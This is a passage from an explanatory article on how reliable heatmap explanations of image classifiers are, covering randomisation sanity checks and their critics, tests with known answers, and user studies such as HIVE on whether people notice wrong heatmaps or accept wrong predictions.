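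Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed too, although its SSIM scores were similar to those of the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation failed most clearly. It is a variant of the gradient method that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM and had brought out the stripes of Selvaraju and colleagues' tiger cat, hardly changed either. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those for a network with random weights.

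Integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, both gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird in the test photograph after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Randomisation had changed which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but a viewer who saw only the strength of the values would hardly notice. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that gradient times input also kept showing the bird on another network, VGG-19, whichever layer was random.

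### Why an edge detector draws similar pictures

An edge detector marks the places where an image changes sharply. It uses no model and no training data, so its output can't explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with heatmaps for the same photographs and found that some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. In a photograph of a bird, an edge detector outlines the bird, and viewers expect a good explanation to highlight the bird too.

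One reason a heatmap can resemble the image is that several methods multiply their result by the image itself. For example, a row of five pixels from a white digit on a black background might have the values 0, 0, 9, 8 and 0. Multiplying these by the random numbers 0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.6 gives 0, 0, 4.5, −3.2 and 0. The stroke of the digit is still visible, although random numbers have replaced the ones meant to describe the model.

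Convolutional networks can also produce edges without any multiplication by the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at position $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\, w_{mn}$$

where $w$ holds the filter's nine weights and $a$ is 1 where the filter is active and 0 where it isn't. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the filter is either active everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge it is active in some places and not in others, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that something similar occurs in deep networks. It would fit an observation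 in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* about SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad passes the randomisation test, but its map of the bird turned into a noisy edge picture rather than complete noise.

An edge filter can beat real heatmap methods at finding the right pixels. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, trained networks to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks on various backgrounds, a task where the pixels that distinguish the two classes are known. When the blocks could move and rotate on a smoothly varying background, an edge filter outperformed nearly all of the 16 methods they tested, though they warned that the blocks stood out unusually clearly there. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) later found that edge filters failed on MRI scans with artificial lesions that had no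 clear edges. Edge filters do well when the object has a sharp outline, which is also when a map of edges will look most like an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at a heatmap is not enough to tell whether it explains the model or is only a processed copy of the image. They described their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

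### Objections to the randomisation test

The first reply came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients. *A Note about* answered the same group's earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had ignored the signs of the values in the maps. Sundararajan and Taly also noted that nearly 80% of a typical digit picture is black, and so has a value of zero in any map made with a black baseline. Any two maps of the same picture therefore agree on most pixels, whatever the networks do. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as the network was randomised. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4,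 and could go no lower because both maps had been multiplied by the same picture.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addressed this criticism by reporting correlations with and without signs. The two groups largely agree on the numbers. Integrated gradients respond to the model, but a common way of drawing them hides the response. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and that careless drawing can lose information.

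Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task. A digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and two similar maps may both be right. So they designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of categories and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation, the method that had failed most clearly in 2018, passed this test. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. Their evidence is mostly example pictures, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the model.

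The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four heatmap methods on three networks that locate objects in pictures. They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored how sensitive each method was to the network's weights. All four methods scored 7 on the EfficientDet-D0 network, but guided backpropagation scored only 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient method only in how it handles ReLU steps, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are practically the same on that network.

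Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two flaws in the way the test scores methods. One is that noise does well. SSIM contains the fraction

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far two maps vary together in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies alone, and $C$ is a constant. If a method simply outputs random numbers, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero and the fraction is very small. The test treats low similarity as a good result, so a worthless method gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

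The other flaw is that randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers unchanged until the end. If these layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong responses also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of detectors responds at least ten times as strongly as another group of the same size. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derived, the weaker group's contribution will exceed a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time under random weights. In some networks, signals can also bypass a layer. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated with the original ones. The model had barely changed, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't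 have changed much either.

They recommended using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the scoring. One version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, to reduce the advantage that noisy methods have. Another measures how much more complex a map becomes once all the model's weights are random. With the complexity measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked slightly above Grad-CAM.

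None of the critics disputes the basic principle that an explanation of a model must depend on the model, and none has shown that people can recognise this dependence by eye. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) still describes visual inspection as insufficient. The ranking of methods no longer holds, and neither does the case for a general ban on guided backpropagation, though the bone X-rays are still a good reason to test it on the particular network and task before using it. Passing the two tests also proves little; *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient.

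Researchers now use the test more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary check. The choice of measure can still decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps from before and after randomisation had a similarity of 0.963 on one measure, where 1 means identical, but the most important tenth of each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, and such maps can score high on the first measure even when their peaks are in different places. Heatmaps can also change when the model's prediction does not, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives as one reason not to rely on them alone.

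### Tests in which the right answer is known

A heatmap can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong pixels. To check for this, researchers need to know which pixels the model used. Designing images with known relevant objects isn't enough, because the model may ignore some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre. A heatmap that left the centre blank would have been faithful, but a researcher who assumed the network used everything relevant would have marked it wrong.

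Zhang and colleagues therefore built networks and set every weight by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights. It takes an image of coloured patches on a plain background, counts the pixels of each colour in the patches and outputs the most common colour. The answer depends on every pixel in the patches and none in the background. The researchers scored each heatmap from 0 to 1, combining the share of the highlighted area that was relevant with the share of the relevant area that was highlighted. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

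Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a nearly black grey. LIME failed with one program for dividing the picture into patches and passed with another. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers considered only pixels that supported the answer and allowed for its coarse grid. It found most of these pixels but also coloured their surroundings. Another method, DeepSHAP, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the answer with those that counted against it.

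Zhang and colleagues did not test transformers. Counting colours is much simpler than recognising animals, so failure at it is more informative than success. In practice, the failures are hard to prevent because nobody can look up the correct baseline for a photograph of an elephant.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied trained networks instead, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In a second version, half of each animal's pictures had the watermark, so it was no help in telling them apart. A third version had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their accuracy score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

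The researchers then measured how strongly five heatmap methods highlighted the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. The watermark stood out for all the networks, though it should have stood out most for those that relied on it if the maps reflected what the networks had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation, while the network's training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter.

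In a well-known 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a heatmap had revealed that a network relied on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. The network may well have done so, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the heatmap might have highlighted the watermark even if it had not.

Highlighting the watermark wasn't always a mistake. Even the networks that had never seen a watermark in training did worse on some watermarked pictures, with scores falling from 0.90 to 0.85, so the watermark must have affected their output. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the values, a practice Sundararajan and Taly criticized in 2018, and this may have hidden differences between the networks. Their five methods included integrated gradients but not Grad-CAM, so the result may not apply to the maps most common in medical imaging.

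## Do people notice when a heatmap is wrong?

Some wrong heatmaps should be easy to spot. If a program estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces and the heatmap highlights the wall behind them, users can tell without looking inside the network that something is wrong with either the program or the heatmap. Users who notice might reasonably rely less on the program's estimates.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether people notice when a heatmap is wrong. They ran a randomised trial with 1,058 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant guessed the ages of about ten people in photographs, and the best guessers earned double pay. Most participants saw a neural network's estimate before guessing, and the rest guessed alone. People and networks are both fairly good at this task and often disagree,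 so participants had a real choice about whether to follow the network. The network's estimates in the trial were wrong by 8.5 years on average.

Some groups saw a heatmap along with the estimate. The genuine maps came from the network that made the estimates. Chu and colleagues computed them with integrated gradients, and they mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose. The "spurious" maps came from a different network, which the researchers had trained on doctored photographs. They had multiplied the pixel values outside the face by a factor that depended on the person's age:

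$$\alpha = 0.25 + 4.75 \times \frac{\text{age}}{100}$$

The background factor was 1.2 for a 20-year-old and 4.05 for an 80-year-old, so this network could predict age partly from the background. Its maps often highlighted both the face and the background. The "random" maps were uninformative heatmaps made by software that picked a point near the border of the photograph, scattered 50 soft spots around it and gave them the same colours as the genuine maps.

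The estimates always came from the same good network, so only the maps differed. Participants read a short guide to the maps and were told to consider the map when guessing.

| What participants saw | Average error in years (95% interval) | Distance from the network's estimate, compared with no map | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | | |
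| Estimate, no map | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | baseline | |
| Estimate and genuine map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Estimate and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

People were clearly more accurate when they saw the network's estimate, but adding a map of any kind made no statistically significant difference. The average error was lowest, at 8.0 years, both with the genuine maps and in a treatment with no map, in which the researchers introduced the network as "Pat", a teammate who wasn't perfect.

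People also seemed to get little out of the genuine maps on their own. Participants who saw these maps without the estimates were wrong by an average of 9.7 years, hardly better than people who saw only the photographs. Another group also saw no estimates, but read a sentence about the regions that mattered most, such as the eyes and wrinkles, which the researchers had compiled by going through 200 maps by hand. This summary was apparently easier to use than the maps. The group's average error was 9.4 years, a modest but statistically significant improvement after adjusting for differences between photographs and participants.

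### Noticing the fault and following the model anyway

The random maps got an average rating of 4.71 out of 7, which is above the middle of the scale and only 0.66 points below the genuine ones. However, a single rating covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. A red patch on a wall is easy to understand, so someone who found it unreasonable could still have rated it fairly high. Each participant also saw only one kind of map, so those shown random maps had no genuine ones to compare them with.

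The participants' comments show that at least some of them noticed the problem. One person with random maps gave the estimates little weight because the model seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations". Another thought the model recognised faces poorly, but followed it because the ages sounded mostly correct. Some people with spurious maps complained about highlights on the wall, though only a few said the maps had affected how they used the estimates.

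Following the estimates despite an absurd map made sense in this trial, because the estimates were good and the map was unrelated to them. The participants couldn't have known that. As far as they could tell, the network really was basing its estimates on the wall, in which case they might have been badly wrong on the next photograph.

### What the trial could have missed

Chu and colleagues measured "trust" as the distance between a participant's guess and the network's estimate, with a smaller distance counting as more trust. This distance is an indirect measure of reliance rather than trust. If the network estimates an age of 40, a participant who would have guessed 41 anyway counts as more trusting than one who moves from 60 to 50 in response to the estimate. Random assignment should balance such cases across the groups, but they still add noise.

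Asking people for a guess before they see the AI's estimate would remove this ambiguity. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recommends this because researchers can then count how often people abandon their own answer when the AI disagrees. Chu and colleagues collected first guesses in one treatment, but those participants saw no heatmaps.

The intervals in the table are wide. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline distance between people's guesses and the network's estimates was 3.7 years. Random maps could have increased it by up to 1.48 years, or 40%, and genuine maps could have reduced it by up to 1.08 years. The best estimates are also what one would expect if people noticed the faults, with guesses closer to the network's when the map was genuine and further away when it was not. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that wrong maps reduce reliance,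 but it doesn't rule out a drop large enough to matter in practice.

The same goes for accuracy. The researchers calculated that they had enough guesses for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between two groups, and the gap between the genuine and random maps was 0.7 years. The real chance was probably lower than 93%, because their calculation counted guesses instead of people, and ten guesses by one person are less informative than ten guesses by different people.

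Chu and colleagues also separately analyzed 1,802 guesses that were better than average even though the network's estimate was worse than average. Here, people with random maps stayed 1.0 year further from the estimate (interval 0.1 to 2.4), which would be useful caution. But the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. It is also hard to interpret because they selected cases by the participants' final guesses, which would usually have excluded anyone who made a large error by following the network.

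### Picture or caption?

The age-guessing trial used heatmaps that visibly missed the face. In many real cases, the heatmap would look plausible whichever kind of evidence the model used, and the user has to work out from the colours which kind it was. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment on this problem. The paper introduces TCAV, a method that scores how much a concept such as "stripes" influences a network's output, and the experiment tested whether heatmaps could convey the same kind of information.

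The researchers took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each one. They then trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. A network trained with only correct captions could learn to read the word and ignore the picture, while one trained with only random captions could learn only from the picture. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If it stayed accurate, it must have been able to use the picture.

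Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at heatmaps for the two extreme networks, one with only correct captions and one with only random ones. Each worker did six tasks for one network, covering the three kinds of object and two heatmap methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, they saw four pictures with heatmaps. They then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, from one to ten, and how confident they were, on a five-point scale.

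The heatmaps led workers to the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fifty people doing six tasks each make about 300 judgements, so the extra two points could easily be luck. Both networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs. But workers who saw maps for the network with correct captions thought the caption mattered more, and those who saw maps for the network with random captions noticed no clear difference between caption and picture, although random words couldn't have helped it recognise a cab. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods conveyed the right answer, the other didn't.

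The workers were very confident in similar shares of their right and wrong answers, so their confidence was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

The maps probably caused some of the mistakes. Letters have sharp edges, and Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmap methods respond to edges whatever the network has learned. If the map is bright on the caption for that reason, even a careful reader will draw the wrong conclusion. Because the experiment tested maps and readers together, we can't separate the maps' errors from the readers'. The correct answers were also approximate, because a network that can manage without captions may still give them some weight when they are present. The researchers were also promoting TCAV, an alternative to heatmaps, but they did not show its scores to the workers, so we don't know whether people would have read those any better.

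### Nonsense that did lower trust

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that in some earlier studies, explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, while in others, nonsensical explanations lowered it.

The cat-and-dog experiment by Nourani and colleagues belongs to the second kind, because boxes on the background lowered students' expectations of the program. The researchers detected no difference in this effect between the programs that were right 95% and 70% of the time, but with 60 students they could have missed one. The students did notice the odd boxes, rating them far lower as explanations than the sensible ones.

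But the students' lower opinion of the program doesn't prove that they noticed a faulty explanation. Nourani and colleagues warn that a highlight on a patch of grass may be faithful, since the model may really use the grass. A user who sees it can blame either the model for using the grass or the heatmap for misrepresenting the model. These students apparently blamed the program. That would have been right for Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier, but wrong for a good model with a bad heatmap.

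*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied how faithful its explanations were, using highlighted words instead of image regions. Participants imagined running a company's social media pages for teenagers. They first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones on their own. They then sorted the same tweets again, this time described as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's answers in view, and filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or didn't finish, 286 participants remained, about 32 in each of nine groups.

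The experiment used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The worst was essentially the best with its training labels swapped, so it nearly always gave the wrong answer. Each classifier came with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. A typical tweet had 14 or 15 words, and the highlights covered about four of them.

The researchers checked that the faithful highlights deserved the name by deleting all the other words and running the classifier again. In the tweets that participants saw, the four faithful words were enough to reproduce the original answer in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 64% to 74% for four random words. Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, her master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the average trust scores for all nine groups:

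| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

Random highlights led to less trust than faithful ones only for the middling classifier. People who saw random highlights for that classifier also felt they understood it less, rating their understanding 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.82 for faithful highlights and 3.70 for none. For the best classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered trust by about the same amount. Papenmeier and colleagues think this is because even faithful highlights reflect statistical patterns, which don't match the reasons a person would give. For the worst classifier, neither kind made a difference to trust.

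Highlights didn't significantly raise average trust scores in any group. This agrees with Nourani and colleagues' finding that sensible boxes did no better than no boxes, and goes against the worry that any explanation will persuade people.

### Why the results differ

People can react only to faults they can see, and the studies differ in how visible the faults were. In the picture-or-caption experiment, a heatmap could reasonably highlight either the caption or the cab. In the tweets, random highlights were easier to recognize as wrong in some cases than in others, because four random words out of 14 will sometimes include the insult that gave the tweet its label. In one of the ten sets of tweets, the best classifier reproduced its own answer 93% of the time from the random words alone. Participants who got that set saw random highlights that were nearly as informative as the faithful ones.

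Visibility can't fully explain these results, though. The random maps in the age-guessing trial and the weak boxes in the cat-and-dog experiment both highlighted the background, but only the boxes had a detectable effect. None of these studies settles what happens when an unfaithful explanation looks entirely sensible, a question Papenmeier and colleagues left to future research. Users would have nothing odd to notice in that case, so few would probably catch the fault.

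A second difference is what users can tell about the model's accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy both strongly affected people's trust and their willingness to follow its predictions. Accuracy also mattered more than the highlights in the tweet experiment. Every group with the 97% classifier trusted it more than any group with the 76% one, and the 3% classifier was always trusted least. Participants also rated the 3% classifier as less predictable than the 97% one, although they could have predicted its answers just as well by reversing the correct ones.

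A user who sees a few mistakes may start looking for reasons and find one in nonsensical highlights. That would explain why random words harmed trust more than faithful ones did for the 76% classifier, which made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, but not for the 97% classifier, which usually made one or none. This explanation fits the cat-and-dog experiment less well, because the odd boxes there lowered expectations even for a program that was right 95% of the time. Chu and colleagues thought faulty maps might matter more if participants didn't know how accurate the network was, but withholding that information from two further groups made no significant difference. Perhaps participants judged the network by its estimates anyway, as the one who found the ages "mostly correct" did. Ages are a poor basis for that judgement, since nobody can tell from a face whether an estimate of 47 is off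 by two years or ten.

Whether people seem to notice a wrong heatmap may also depend on what researchers ask them to do. Nourani and colleagues had students judge a box 40 times and then predict how often the program would be right. Chu and colleagues asked people to guess an age each time and to give one opinion of the explanations at the end. They sorted the 75 best guessers' accounts of how they had used the network's prediction into categories that included ignoring it, starting from it and adjusting their own guess towards it. None of the categories involved the map. Similarly, many participants in the online experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* spent little time on the explanations, and people who barely look at a map won't notice that it is wrong. A task that depends on the map can reveal harm that a rating would miss. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability*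 (2025), for instance, people trained with an uninformative heatmap were worse at predicting the model's output than people trained with no explanation.

People's reported trust can differ from their behaviour, even within one experiment. Participants in the tweet study said they trusted the 97% classifier most when it had no highlights, yet they were more likely to replace a correct answer with its mistake when it had faithful highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people may be less aware of their reasons when they act than when they fill in a questionnaire. The behavioural evidence is thin, because such an accurate classifier gave participants very few mistakes to follow. Papenmeier reports that of the 30 people who saw it with faithful highlights, only 14 ever had the chance to replace a correct answer with a mistake, and four did.

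## Do heatmaps make people trust wrong predictions?

Most of the experiments on wrong heatmaps paired a faulty heatmap with a reasonably good model. Users of a real system may just as easily see a genuine heatmap with a wrong prediction. To find out whether the heatmap then causes over-reliance, researchers have to compare how often people accept wrong predictions with and without a heatmap, but one of the largest studies measured only what people do with one.

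### Judging a prediction by its heatmap

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies on Mechanical Turk with 50 people each. They tested two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and the maps from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of a picture. They also tested explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which explain a prediction by matching parts of the picture to similar patches in the training pictures. Some tests used photographs of 200 species of bird, which few people can tell apart. Others used ImageNet, a collection of photographs of animals and everyday objects in 1,000 categories. The researchers hid the names of the predicted categories, so participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

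In one task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for a single prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table gives the share of predictions they judged correct. The last column is calculated from the other figures, as explained below.

| Explanation | Photographs | Share of correct predictions accepted | Share of wrong predictions accepted | Sensitivity |
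|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

Participants accepted about 60% of the wrong predictions on average, and more than half in every test. In the Grad-CAM test on birds, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation.

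### Separating poor judgement from a lean

People may accept a wrong prediction because they can't tell it from a correct one, or because they tend to say "correct" whatever they see. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that viewers find each heatmap more or less convincing, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct predictions and one for wrong ones. The viewer says "correct" whenever the impression is above some threshold.

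*Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it, we convert each acceptance rate into a number of standard deviations with the function $z$, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1, and then subtract. For Grad-CAM on birds:

$$d' = z(0.724) - z(0.672) \approx 0.595 - 0.445 = 0.15$$

A viewer with a sensitivity of 0 can't tell correct predictions from wrong ones. If half the predictions are correct and the viewer has no bias toward calling them correct or wrong, a viewer with a sensitivity of 0.15 would be right 53% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 1 would be right 69%.

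The lean, written $c$, depends on where the viewer puts the threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(0.724) + z(0.672)\big) \approx -0.52$$

A value of 0 means no lean, and a negative value means a lean towards "correct". A viewer with this threshold who couldn't tell correct predictions from wrong ones would accept about 70% of all predictions, which is close to what the participants did.

This calculation uses group averages, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points for correct predictions and 24.3 for wrong ones. Averaging can understate people's sensitivity if some tend to accept predictions and others tend to reject them. Suppose one person accepts 93% of correct predictions and 69% of wrong ones, and another accepts 31% and 7%. Each has a sensitivity of 0.98, but their average rates, 62% and 38%, give only 0.61. The participants may therefore have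 been somewhat better at judging the birds than 0.15 suggests.

### Choosing among four predictions

A tendency to judge predictions correct can't help people choose between them. In their main task, Kim and colleagues showed participants a photograph with four predictions, each with its own explanation, and asked which prediction was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's answer was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

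The 71.2% is less useful than it looks, because users don't know in advance whether the model is right. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the two bird figures give a weighted average of 62%. A user would be right more often by accepting the model's top answer without looking at the heatmaps.

Participants may have picked out the heatmap for the model's answer and assumed that answer was correct. Kim and colleagues also asked them which of the four options the model had predicted. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants got this right 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The heatmaps therefore contained some information about the model's answer even when they contained almost none about the correct one, as expected from Chen and colleagues' argument.

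BagNet always predicts the category with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to choose the map with the most red and the least blue to identify its prediction. On birds, they identified it 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because the maps for the model's leading candidates looked too similar.

Telling people the correct category didn't help either. When the researchers showed it alongside ImageNet pictures, people's accuracy with Grad-CAM on correctly classified pictures fell from 51.2% to 49.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the category name made people favour heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, but a two-point difference between groups of 50 could easily be chance.

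People still valued the explanations. At the end of each study, after participants had learned their scores, the researchers asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2% more for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9% more for a self-driving car. These averages cover all four kinds of explanation. The question invited people to name a higher figure, and the choice was hypothetical, so the exact percentages may be too high. But participants wanted the largest gain in accuracy before giving up explanations in the setting where an undetected error would do the most harm, even though they had just found it hard to detect errors with these explanations.

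### What would people have accepted anyway?

HIVE had no group that judged predictions without an explanation. Kim and colleagues left it out because they had hidden the category names, so such a group would have had no relevant information. That is a good reason for measuring how well people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, but a weaker one for measuring their tendency to answer "correct". People with no information can still have that tendency, for example because they might assume that models are usually right. The study shows that heatmaps did little to help people spot errors, but we can't attribute the tendency to answer "correct" to the heatmaps alone.

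Other experiments do include the comparison, though *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2024 review of 68 studies, shows how much their tasks differ. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a task similar to HIVE's, asking 320 people whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. About half saw ImageNet pictures, and the rest saw pictures of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the label, a short definition, three sample pictures from the category, and the classifier's confidence as a percentage. One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw genuine heatmaps, one group's made with Grad-CAM and the other's with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of the picture that best preserve the label's score when the rest is hidden. Another group saw an uninformative heatmap from separate software that finds the most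 eye-catching object in a picture. The last group saw three similar pictures from the training set instead of a heatmap.

The table covers ordinary photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Wrong labels accepted, ImageNet | Wrong labels accepted, dogs | Correct labels accepted, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2% | 58.3% | 75.1% |
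| Grad-CAM | 40.6% | 60.5% | 77.9% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 39.7% | 67.5% | 79.0% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 39.6% | 53.8% | 71.2% |
| Three similar pictures | 36.7% | 67.0% | 79.6% |

On ImageNet, heatmaps made almost no difference to how often people accepted a wrong label. Most people know what a teapot looks like and can reject a bad label without help. On dogs, people who saw no heatmap accepted 58.3% of the wrong labels. Their acceptance rates give a sensitivity of 0.47 and a lean of −0.44, compared with 0.50 and −0.52 for the Grad-CAM group. HIVE's Grad-CAM participants also had a lean of −0.52 on birds. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the result without heatmaps suggests that much of the lean in HIVE would have been there anyway.

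Extremal Perturbation is the exception. People who saw its maps accepted 9 percentage points more of the wrong dog labels than people who saw none, but only 4 points more of the correct ones. Each figure rests on roughly 300 judgements by about 30 people, so Grad-CAM's 2-point gap means little, but a 9-point gap is harder to dismiss. The Extremal Perturbation group's overall accuracy on dogs, which includes photographs the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail, was also significantly worse, at 56.7% compared with 61.7%. On the altered dog photographs too, explanations of every kind tended to make people agree with the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because the heatmaps covered a broad region of the dog's body without picking out the feature that distinguishes one breed from another. The similar pictures also led people to accept more wrong dog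 labels, so the effect isn't limited to heatmaps.

The uninformative heatmap made people more sceptical. They accepted fewer of both the wrong and the correct dog labels than people who saw no heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the maps. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that explanations act as a general signal of competence and can increase over-reliance "just by their presence". These results don't support that finding for heatmaps, because the overlay people followed least was the one that had nothing to do with the classifier.

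### Can people foresee the model's mistakes?

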